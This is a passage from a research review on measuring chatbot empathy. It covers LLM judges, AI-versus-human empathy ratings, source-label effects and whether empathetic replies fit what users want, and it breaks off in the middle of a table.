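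To check whether EMPA's score depends on the user's needs, the researchers kept 251 replies the same and changed what the user was supposed to want. The effect score fell in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 on average but a median of 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for much of the change. This supports the claim that EMPA measures more than warm wording. The test doesn't show that real users would feel better after a high-scoring conversation, and the researchers compared the scores with human judgments only in a small pilot.

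### One reply, two scores

The labeled reply to the birthday message in the previous section validated feeling "hurt and overlooked", gave advice and ended with "You're not alone in feeling this way." A rater could reasonably score it as follows.

| Instrument | Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions | 2 out of 2 | It apologizes and expresses concern |
| EPITOME | Interpretations | 2 out of 2 | It names feelings the writer had only implied |
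| EPITOME | Explorations | 0 out of 2 | It asks nothing |
| EMPA | Cognitive | +1 − 2 = −1 | It identifies the hurt, but in stock phrases |
| EMPA | Affective | +1 − 2 = −1 | It validates the hurt, but by formula |
| EMPA | Proactive | +1 − 2 = −1 | It affirms and advises, but generically |

The reply scores 4 out of 6 on EPITOME. Under EMPA, with the starting values above, ΔE is −19/13, or about −1.5, meaning the reply made things worse. The score is negative because EMPA requires the judge to deduct points on all three dimensions for "performative" empathy. If the judge considered the same sentences sincere, there would be no such deductions and ΔE would be about +1.5.

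That decision depends partly on the persona card. A user who welcomes any kind word may accept "You're not alone", while a guarded user may find it clichéd. EPITOME doesn't measure this difference because the rater only checks what the reply contains. EMPA does, but its result then depends heavily on a single judgment about sincerity.

### Can a language model judge empathy?

Most large studies now use LLM judges, so the value of their scores depends on whether a model can recognize empathy in text. Kumar and colleagues tested this most directly in a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They sampled 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one side described a problem and a person tried to help. The topics ranged from awkward social incidents to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

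Each dataset came with its own framework, and together the four frameworks contain 21 questions:

- Empathetic Dialogues (3 questions) asks for one overall rating of empathy, plus ratings of relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME (3 questions) covers the mechanisms described above.
- Perceived Empathy (9 questions) asks onlookers how far a reply would make the person feel, for example, understood, validated or cared for.
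- Lend an Ear (6 questions), which the team developed itself, covers both good and bad habits, such as encouraging the person to say more, giving unsolicited advice and dismissing emotions.

Three experts answered every question about every conversation in the relevant dataset, giving 3,150 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same, using a guide to empathic communication and three examples with experts' scores. The models' ratings were similar, so the main results use Gemini's. Crowd workers also gave 2,844 ratings.

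The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. The first column of figures in the table shows the median agreement for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns show how well the model and the crowd agreed with the median expert rating.

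| Question | Expert and expert | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply explore the person's experience? (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it offer practical support? (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
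| Does it show understanding overall? (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Does it communicate understanding? (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The model's ratings matched the experts' much more closely than the crowd's did, and about as closely as the experts' ratings matched each other. The second comparison slightly favors the model, because the median of three experts contains less random error than one expert's rating and is easier to match. The experts were also three of the study's authors, and the model's instructions contained the team's own account of good empathic communication.

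The model was very good at spotting visible behaviors such as questions and advice, but poor at recognizing when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which is one of the faults a developer would most want a judge to catch. The experts reached a kappa of 0.49 on the same conversations, so the model's poor result probably isn't explained by rarity alone, though dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, which can lower kappa.

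Crowd workers were more generous than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through, while individual crowd workers labeled it as validating, showing understanding or encouraging the person to say more. Lay raters can also miss when a reply endorses a mistaken view. But Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that participants reliably recognized replies that met the experts' criteria as expressing more empathy.

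People wrote all the supportive messages in the 200 conversations. A judge that works well on human messages, with their bluntness and stories, may do worse on chatbot replies, which are polished and nearly all contain validation.

### Why expert agreement limits the check

There is no objective measure of a reply's empathy, so researchers compare a judge's ratings with experts' ratings. The comparison is less informative when the experts disagree. Suppose each expert's rating is the right answer plus random error. A flawless judge would then correlate with any one expert at only the square root of the correlation between two experts. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when raters use the scale in similar ways. On EPITOME's interpretations, where experts agreed at 0.29, a flawless judge would reach only about 0.54 with one of them. On explorations, where they agreed at 0.76, the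 limit would be about 0.87. A score of 0.54 on interpretations wouldn't, by itself, show whether the judge was flawless or mediocre.

The model's agreement with the experts tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, concludes in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." Clearer questions can improve agreement. Experts agreed well on whether a reply asked about the person's experience, but poorly on whether it "communicated an understanding" of it. Training helps too. The experts in this study had little training in the specific frameworks, while trained raters using another scheme for comforting messages have reached an agreement of 0.73 on a similar measure.

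Other ways of reporting accuracy can hide the problem. If researchers split a seven-point scale into "empathetic" and "not empathetic", the result depends on where they draw the line. Kumar and colleagues found that a convenient cutoff could produce a perfect F1 score for every question in Perceived Empathy, even though most of the kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

Experts who agree with each other may still disagree with the person who needed support. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had shared their problems. The crowd's median agreement with these recipients was low (0.33), and the experts' was even lower (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have given generous ratings out of politeness, which would make them look more alike than they are. Recipients may also value things that the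 experts' frameworks leave out.

The SENSE-7 results are similar. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o predict users' average ratings, on five levels, for 672 of the conversations. It chose the exact level 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level. It was within one level in 96% of cases, but always guessing "good" would have achieved 97%, because users rated so few conversations as poor. The predictions did correlate weakly with the ratings (0.37), so they contained some information about them. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one might do better, though no model has access to expectations that users never expressed. An LLM judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for an expert when rating clearly defined behaviors, but a weak substitute for users' own ratings.

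### Length, short tests and familiar phrases

A longer reply has more chances to include whatever a rubric rewards, so length can raise a score without improving the support. However, Suh and colleagues found no significant effect of length on users' ratings of SENSE-7 replies, which averaged about 1,370 characters. The sentence limit in *HEART* removed most of the advantage of longer replies, but it also excluded the long, advice-heavy replies that chatbots often write, so the results may not apply to them.

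Tests with a single reply have a different bias. They favor advice, which looks complete immediately, over questions, which the user has no chance to answer. They also can't reveal whether a chatbot repeats itself or forgets what the user said, which were common complaints in SENSE-7.

Simulated users make long tests practical, but they don't behave exactly like real people. Zhang and colleagues note that general-purpose LLMs tend to play users who are too cooperative. EMPA corrects for this with guarded personas, whose cards specify what they want to hear. One simulated user, a 23-year-old preparing for a graduate entrance exam, dislikes motivational slogans and wants recognition for her determination. Satisfying her shows that a model can infer a preference the test's designers wrote. Real users may be less consistent, change the subject or leave.

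Judges can also favor a familiar style. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon, EMPA's score fell in 82% of cases, while a simpler measure rose on average. In the paper's results table, that measure is a direct LLM judge without a rubric, but in the text it is one component of EMPA's own score, so it is unclear how far the result applies to LLM judges in general.

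In *HEART*, LLM judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of choices, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (79.5%). Where the human raters were divided, the judges' agreement with them dropped to 61.3%. When the judges disagreed with people, they more often chose warm but generic replies such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." Judges from different companies agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. The researchers didn't let a judge score models from its own family, but this precaution does little if all the judges favor the same phrases.

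## Are chatbots rated as more empathetic than people?

When readers don't know who wrote a reply, they usually rate chatbot replies as more empathetic than human ones. The average gap is medium to large, but most studies asked onlookers to judge short texts, and some of the human writers were volunteers answering strangers. Readers also rate the same reply lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

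### Doctors on Reddit

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answer 195 medical questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Clinicians compared each answer with a physician's original reply, without knowing the source of either. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic and 4.6% of the physicians', according to Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. The clinicians preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of evaluations, and its replies were much longer, as *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* notes.

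Forum replies don't represent ordinary medical care well. The physicians answered strangers for free, without seeing their medical records. People who post on such forums are often desperate and struggling to get timely care, so their questions may not be typical either.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, looked more closely at 65 of the question-and-reply sets. Trained students, who didn't know AI was involved, coded each reply on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians' replies averaged 2.42 for seeming rushed, and the chatbot's averaged 1.11. The chatbot's replies scored higher on validation (1.81 against 1.19) and on personalized, active listening (2.41 against 1.56).

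One of these questions came from a 28-year-old who might have had a narrowed aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT called the anxiety "understandable", explained the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional. The physician said the figure described people who never get treated, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." The chatbot's reply is tidier and validates more, but only the physician's addresses the statistic that had frightened the patient, a difference that a single empathy rating could easily fail to capture.

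### Three reviews and their averages

Three reviews have since pooled studies of this kind. All three favor AI, by different amounts.

| Review | Human writers | Data pooled | Average advantage for AI (SMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howcroft and colleagues | Health professionals | 13 studies | 0.87 |
| Richter and colleagues | Mostly physicians | 4 studies | 1.02 |
| *AI-Generated Empathy* | Varied, including trained crisis responders | 19 effect sizes | 0.54 |

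Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 favored AI. They could pool 13 of the 15, including one that favored doctors. The pooled standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favor of AI, which means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. All the pooled studies used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the estimate applies to models that are now several generations old. The SMD was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, but the GPT-3.5 figure was too uncertain to rule out no advantage.

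Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, had only four studies with suitable data, and the plausible range for their estimate is wide, from 0.44 to 1.60. They also give an odds ratio of 9.8 for the Ayers result, but 9.8 is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio would be about 17.

Ong and colleagues' 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, has the lowest average. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 of its effect sizes favored AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is a standardized mean difference (SMD) corrected for small samples, so the formula doesn't explain the gap between the reviews.

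The human writers probably explain more of it. Health professionals often write to pass on medical information, and may be short of time. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the design that Ong and colleagues found most often used descriptions of people who needed support, so the human writers were presumably trying to be supportive too. A person trying to comfort someone should be harder to beat on empathy than one explaining a blood test. Gueorguieva and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their freelancers, who were paid to write empathetically, averaged 3.71 out of 5, while the three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20, a standardized gap of only 0.37 to 0.45.

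The two estimates may not conflict, since the plausible range for Howcroft and colleagues' average runs from 0.54 to 1.20. Results in the individual studies ranged from −0.99 (favoring doctors) to 2.08, and almost none of that variation appears to be due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to the result for any particular clinic or chatbot.

The rating scales are another weakness. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure, often a single question. The other study used the validated CARE scale, which has ten questions about a consultation. It found the smallest advantage of any pooled study that favored AI (0.15), but one study isn't enough to show that the scale was the reason.

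### The dermatology exceptions

The two studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review in which people were rated more empathetic than chatbots both involved dermatologists. Skin complaints are unlikely to be the reason, because the studies were unusual in other ways.

In the first, by Reynolds and colleagues, dermatologists replied to their own patients, whose records they could see. Physicians who rated the replies found the dermatologists more empathetic than GPT-3.5. Raters who weren't physicians also scored the dermatologists higher, but the difference wasn't significant. Only one other study in the review had professionals replying to their own patients. Its raters found GPT-4 more empathetic, but by 0.48, well below the average. Knowing the patient may therefore narrow or even reverse the gap, although two studies are too few to be confident.

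In the second exception, by Li and colleagues, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chat transcripts, and nobody gave an overall rating. Dermatologists used more of these expressions in total, but Med-PaLM 2, a Google model specialized in medical questions, used more expressions of compassion. Nobody had told the model to be empathetic, so the result may be due more to the counting method and the model's instructions than to the dermatologists themselves.

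### Patients as judges, and the limits of text

Raters in all 15 studies judged answers to questions they hadn't asked themselves. Some of the raters were patients, and their ratings were mixed. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic and more useful than those of an expert panel. In a study of lupus questions, patients rated GPT-4 higher than rheumatologists in English (by 1.32 points on a ten-point scale) but not significantly higher in Chinese.

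Another panel of patients saw no advantage for the chatbot. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* compared chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general education, both had a median empathy score of 4 out of 5, though the spread of scores slightly favored the physicians. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trustworthiness ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians.

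The best answer to the onlooker objection is a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which people described a difficult situation of their own and then rated the reply they received. Replies from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, made them feel more heard than replies from other people did. The experiment shows that chatbots can still be rated higher when recipients do the rating. But the human responders had no training, as Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* points out, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would be rated higher than a good counselor.

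The restriction to text is harder to overcome. Every study in Howcroft and colleagues' review scored written words. Even in the one where patients spoke to the system, raters read a transcript. Raters in such studies can't see a doctor lean forward or hear her pause or lower her voice. The ratings are relevant to people who write to a chatbot, since they receive only text, but they can't support a general claim that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors. None of the studies compared a speaking chatbot to a professional.

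### Are longer replies simply rated higher?

*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) introduced the Chatbot Compassion Quotient, a test of nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that the hospital has lost a blood sample. ChatGPT, Claude and healthcare professionals recruited online each wrote what they would say. Thirty people rated the replies for compassion without being told who had written them. Both chatbots, in versions from January 2024, averaged 4.1 out of 5, and the professionals averaged 2.6. Chatbots often write more than people, and readers may take length as a sign of effort.

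Length accounted for about 48% of the variation in the average scores. The lowest-scoring reply was a professional's four short sentences about the blood sample, ending "Sorry about that." The highest was Claude's four-paragraph apology for a long wait in an emergency department, which offered a blanket, water and snacks. But the chatbots wrote most of the long replies, so the calculation can't separate the effect of length from whatever else they did better. Claude's reply, for example, was also more specific and more apologetic than the professional's. It also made offers in a script that staff might find harder to fulfil during a busy shift.

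Length probably contributes to the chatbots' advantage, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than those of surgeons and other providers, but its brief replies didn't. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 scored higher than the human writers even though its replies averaged 147 words and theirs averaged 234. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher, with replies the same length as the human ones. The *HEART* benchmark limited all replies to three sentences, and its raters still chose the models' replies more often than the human ones.

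These two studies also recruited people specifically for the task, which helps answer the objection that the human writers weren't trying. *HEART* included models as recent as GPT-5, so the advantage isn't confined to the older systems in the medical reviews. In Ong and colleagues' review, AI replies scored higher than even those of trained crisis responders.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton argues that a language model blends a vast number of human attempts at comfort, which removes the clumsy parts. Similarly, when many people guess the weight of a cow, their errors tend to cancel out and the average beats most individual guesses. This explanation fits the template that most models follow, but it is probably incomplete because developers also train models on ratings, which favors replies that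 raters like over average ones.

### Feeling empathy and failing to express it

A low rating doesn't mean that a human writer cared less. In their coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked 968 people to support an LLM that played someone with a personal or workplace problem, such as a death in the family or a lost job. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes. An LLM judge scored the participants' messages on the six habits in the team's Lend an Ear framework. For example, it rewarded validation and penalized unsolicited advice.

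People who described themselves as more empathetic scored no better than anyone else. Participants' answers on two questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. In 87% of reports, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge found that 9% had done so effectively. About a fifth of the messages were the kind that guides to supportive listening advise against, such as "You just need to move on."

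Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect": people feel for someone but don't know how to put it into words. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the name suggests, because participants knew they were practicing with an AI, and feeling sorry for a fictional character may differ from feeling sorry for a friend. The questionnaires also measured how empathetic people thought they were in general, rather than what they felt in the conversation.

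After the first and second conversations, some participants received coaching. One group watched two videos totaling about a minute and a half, another got personal feedback from an LLM, and a third got both.

| Coaching | Average gain over no coaching (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
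| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The average gains are large for such brief training, but roughly three-quarters of those who received both kinds of coaching didn't improve by more than measurement error could explain. Coached participants gave less advice, validated more and asked the other person to say more, without making their conversations longer. They rarely copied the coach's sentences, and their replies didn't become more like the chatbot template. When four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, did the same task, they scored highly, but their replies were far more alike than the people's were.

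The coach taught much the same habits that the judge scored highly, so part of the gain may come from people learning what the judge looks for. Human raters had similar preferences, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. The paper estimates that an observer would prefer a conversation with the AI coach's average gain over one without it about two-thirds of the time, but its statistical model implies about 58%. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted or helped a real person in distress.

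*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that did use a real support community. People writing supportive replies on TalkLife received AI suggestions as they wrote. Other TalkLife users found the assisted replies more empathetic 46.9% of the time and the unassisted ones 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. If a few suggestions can improve people's replies this much, chatbots' higher empathy ratings come at least partly from skills that people can learn.

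### The same words with a different label

In most of the comparisons above, raters were not told who wrote each reply, but people who use ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI. Researchers test how much this knowledge matters by changing the source label, which is what readers are told, truthfully or not, about who wrote a reply.

Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-generated reply, but some were told that a person had written it. These participants rated the reply as more empathetic and supportive than those who were told the truth, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across different reply lengths, delays and models. The student project *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin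 et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* gives the effect in the first study as 0.34 standard deviations, smaller than the average AI advantage of 0.54.

Because all of Rubin and colleagues' replies came from AI, their studies can't show how the label compares with the wording. Ruben and colleagues tested both. They showed 1,454 people a reply from the Ayers study, written by either ChatGPT or a physician, and told them that it came from either a chatbot or a physician. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

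| Actual writer | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Ratings rose by about a point when ChatGPT rather than a physician wrote the reply, and by about 0.3 when the reply was labeled as a physician's rather than a chatbot's. With honest labels, ChatGPT's replies still rated higher than the physicians' (3.30 versus 2.58). The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's overall averages (3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for physicians) don't fit its averages for the four combinations of writer and label. The researchers also excluded about 1,000 people, many of whom may have missed or disbelieved the label. The physicians' replies were the same hurried forum posts as before, which makes it easier for the wording to outweigh the label.

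In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used human writing closer in purpose to the AI's. People and GPT-4 had written advice to a friend facing a breakup, and the researchers picked the 50 texts from each that earlier readers had found most human. In the first experiment, with 641 people, labelling a text as human or AI had no significant effect on any rating. But nearly a third of the original participants couldn't recall their instructions, so the label may have been too easy to overlook. For the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. Advice labelled as AI then scored lower than advice labelled as human on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and affective empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

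Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a bias against AI, but their results are better read as showing that a label modestly lowers ratings when people notice it. In the second experiment, the label's effects on cognitive and motivational empathy had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012. Neither counted as significant because the study used a threshold of 0.01, but both would pass the more common threshold of 0.05.

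### Which kinds of empathy lose most

Labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its ratings most when it expresses affective empathy, which means sharing the person's feelings. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasized each kind of empathy in turn. People rated replies that showed understanding almost the same under an AI label as under a human one, according to D3, a Harvard research institute with which some of the team were affiliated. The AI label lowered ratings more for replies that emphasized sharing the feeling or wanting to help.

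| Kind of empathy | AI text compared with human text (Festor, second experiment) | Effect of an AI label (Festor, second experiment) | Effect of an AI label (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Higher (4.17 against 3.50) | No significant effect | Almost none |
| Affective | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |
| Motivational | Higher (4.28 against 3.93) | No significant effect, but close | Lower |

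This is roughly what to expect if readers take the label seriously. A chatbot can show that it has understood a message by describing the problem accurately, which readers can check for themselves. To judge whether the writer was moved or wanted to help, they have to rely on what they believe about the writer. This also fits the argument that people are comforted partly because somebody chose to give them attention.

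People rate replies lower when they suspect that AI helped write them, even if no chatbot is openly involved. Anat Perry, who led Rubin and colleagues' research, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) that sincere messages may feel hollow as people start to assume that AI writes everything.

For people who choose to write to a chatbot, the fairest comparison is between AI and human replies that are both correctly labelled. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the AI's advice still scored higher than the human advice on cognitive empathy (3.98 against 3.58) and motivational empathy (4.13 against 3.96), but the human advice scored higher on affective empathy (3.46 against 3.23). These readers were judging advice about someone else's breakup, and the label may matter more when the problem is one's own. Howcroft and colleagues mention emotional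 support chats in which AI-assisted replies scored higher than human ones until the users learned that AI had been involved.

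## Does an empathetic reply serve people who want emotional support?

An empathetic reply often serves people who want emotional support, if they want comfort and are willing to get it from a chatbot. Studies tend to treat these two preferences as one. Someone may want comfort more than advice but want it from a friend, while someone else may prefer a chatbot because it gives quick advice and won't judge them. A high average empathy score doesn't show whether either person got what they wanted.

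### Support that fits the problem

Long before chatbots, psychologists expected support from family and friends to protect people from the effects of stress. But according to *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support* (Goldsmith, 2010), studies of the support people actually received seldom found consistent evidence of this. One explanation was that early studies had treated the bereaved, the ill and the unemployed as if they all needed the same kind of support.

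Optimal matching theory, which Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell set out in 1990, builds on that explanation. As the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* describes it, stress harms people partly through how they interpret a situation and how they cope with it. Support can improve either, but only as far as the type of support matches what the problem requires.

Which kind of support fits depends largely on how much control the person has over the problem. *Expecting Empathy* (Wang and Juan, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that practical support helps most when the person can do something about the problem. AURA Lab's *social support* gives the example of a student who has had a setback. Comfort usually helps more if the cause was beyond the student's control, and information helps more if the student can fix it. The birthday message contains both kinds of problem, because the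 writer can't change the fact that her sister forgot but may be able to influence what happens next year.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In 1992 Cutrona and Julie Suhr studied 60 married people who each told their spouse about a stressful event. How controllable the event was affected how much they valued information, but not how much they valued the other four types of support, so the study is only limited evidence for the theory.

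The theory also matches support to the problem, but the person may want a different kind of support. Someone with a fixable problem may still want sympathy first, and a chatbot that immediately offered a solution would disappoint them.

### How people answer each other on advice forums

Wang and Juan studied how people adjust their replies to different kinds of post. Between May and July 2025, they collected 28,239 posts, each with its top-ranked reply, from Reddit forums on careers, business and personal finance. Software sorted the posts by wording, treating phrases such as "should I" as signs of a decision and first-person phrases such as "I feel stuck" as signs of emotion. A post with both was classed as a decision under stress. An example is a post from someone losing sleep over whether to take a safe but miserable job or an exciting but risky one.

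Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the empathy of each reply from 0 (none) to 3 (sustained over several sentences) and estimated how much of the reply was advice or other practical help.

| | Task questions | Decisions under stress | Emotional disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 19,525 | 3,442 | 5,272 |
| Average empathy of the reply (0 to 3) | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Replies with no empathy | 77.6% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
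| Share of the reply that was practical help | 88% | 83% | 77% |

People facing a stressful decision received about as much empathy as people who only disclosed their feelings, and more practical help. The amount of practical help was almost exactly halfway between the levels for disclosures and task questions, though Wang and Juan describe it as close to the level for task questions. The empathy averages were similar partly because of where the posts came from. Posts in the careers forum received the most empathy of the three forums, and that forum had 58% of the stressful decisions but only 39% of the disclosures, which raised the overall average for decisions. Within that forum, disclosures received more empathy than stressful decisions did (0.66 against 0.57).

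The most common form of empathy in replies to posts about stressful decisions was "behavioral", such as telling the poster what had helped in a similar situation. Much of this could equally count as advice. Claude gave 61% of these replies an empathy score of zero but classified only 48.5% as having no form of empathy, so at least one reply in eight scored zero even though Claude found a form of empathy in it.

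Wang and Juan suggest that chatbots should use almost no empathy for task questions, and a brief acknowledgment followed by structured advice for stressful decisions. That seems sensible and would be a large change from the template most models follow, but the study shows what forum users do rather than what helps. People post in a personal finance forum mostly to get advice. Wang and Juan acknowledge that finding the right level of empathy for chatbots will take experiments with chatbot users.

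The votes on the replies are also inconclusive. Among replies to posts about stressful decisions, Claude's empathy scores averaged 0.37 for the top-voted quarter and 0.50 for the lowest. Wang and Juan take this as a sign that good advice needs less accompanying empathy. But the correlation is tiny (−0.075), and replies with more votes contain slightly more empathy in a regression across all the posts that adjusts for length, post type and forum. Nobody compared Claude's scores with human ratings.

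### Complaints about mismatched replies

In the SENSE-7 study, users often complained that advice came too early. One participant, who had written about the effect of a difficult boss, disliked the chatbot "jumping to solutions right away". The chatbot kept pushing the same solution even when the participant replied by describing more feelings. Another participant described a conflict with a close friend and received a list of five solutions, which the participant said "felt like a general answer to what was a personal question".

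The participant who had received seven productivity tips told the chatbot that the list was overwhelming. The chatbot apologized and sent three more tips. The participant called its empathy superficial and said they would have felt invalidated if a person had replied this way.

A referral can also be a mismatch for someone who wants emotional support. One participant told a chatbot they were heartbroken over suing their sister, and it replied that it couldn't help and recommended a professional. The participant understood why, but added, "that's not how you lead."

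Some of these mismatches were avoidable. When one user typed "simple steps to adopt", the chatbot wrote about adopting a child, but the user wanted to adopt better leadership habits. A clarifying question would have prevented this. Similarly, a chatbot can ask an upset user whether they want ideas or just want to talk, which Suh and colleagues give as an example of an appropriate response.

Before each conversation, participants rated how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). Compared with information tasks, they wanted about 0.7 points more for personal issues and 0.4 points more for work issues. This rating didn't significantly predict how empathetic they later found the chatbot. The researchers didn't test whether people rated the chatbot higher when they got the level of empathy they had asked for, so the result doesn't show that matching that level is unimportant.

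Prompting for empathy helped on average. Suh and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots. GPT-4 with a system prompt that encouraged empathy scored 0.35 points higher on the five-point scale than GPT-4 without it. The prompt covered all seven SENSE-7 categories, including the user's goals and when to give advice, so the improvement may have come from replies that fitted the user better as well as from warmer ones.

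### When people want validation and when they don't

In the preliminary study *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 people judged chatbot replies at three levels of emotional intensity (none, moderate and deep) across twelve everyday scenarios. They often valued deep empathy but preferred a moderate level in some scenarios. The researchers found no robust differences by gender. In interviews, participants appreciated the support but worried that it might not be authentic and that people might come to depend on it. The sample was small, and judging a reply to a scenario is different from receiving one when upset.

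Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US chatbot users in the summer of 2025 for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most wanted empathy when the topic was personal or emotional, but little or none when they were looking up facts or working. One participant valued empathy when asking how to grieve for their father, but not when typing a quick question into the same chat.

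Even on personal topics, people didn't always want validation. One woman liked a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but wanted it to stay neutral about problems with her husband. Another participant said that someone trying to improve doesn't want to hear "you're fine just the way you are." A third wanted to be told politely when they were wrong. In cases like these, a validating reply could end up endorsing a mistaken view.

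The participants also disagreed about which behaviors were empathetic. For some, empathy meant listening without offering solutions, and for others it meant giving practical advice or challenging their opinions. A few suggested letting users adjust the level of empathy or switch it off. Such a setting might help people who want plain facts, but it wouldn't show whether an upset user wants to vent or to solve the problem.

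Empathy could also annoy people when it replaced help. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot made an error or refused a request, then responded to their irritation instead of the problem.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies asked people what kind of reply they wanted and then randomly assigned them to receive that kind or a different one. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Each participant described a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, a situation that had brought up difficult feelings. Before replying, the chatbot showed some participants a short statement of its "thinking", which emphasized either emotional support or expertise, and showed others no statement.

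The emotional statements made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic, while the expert ones made it seem more competent and trustworthy. The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice in every condition, so the different impressions came mainly from how the chatbot introduced that advice.

This design varied the type of problem, which is a poor guide to what someone wants. For example, one participant in the "feelings" condition was overwhelmed by too many tasks and asked for practical help staying calm and focused. A direct test would be to ask people who had written something like the birthday message whether they wanted comfort or advice, randomly give them a reply that did or didn't match their answer, and check a week later whether it had helped. Until someone does this, the case for matching replies to preferences rests on theory, interviews and complaints. I think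 the case is still reasonable, but nobody knows how large the benefit would be.

### Choosing a person but rating the AI higher

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of whether people want an AI to comfort them. Participants chose whether each reply came from a human or an AI, and the replies were always labelled truthfully. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. They then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it on a seven-point scale.

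In the fourth study, participants described six situations of their own, three good and three bad, and chose whether they wanted an AI or a human to reply to each. Some hours later, they received replies to up to two of them. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and a different online participant wrote each human reply.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's advantage in ratings (points) |
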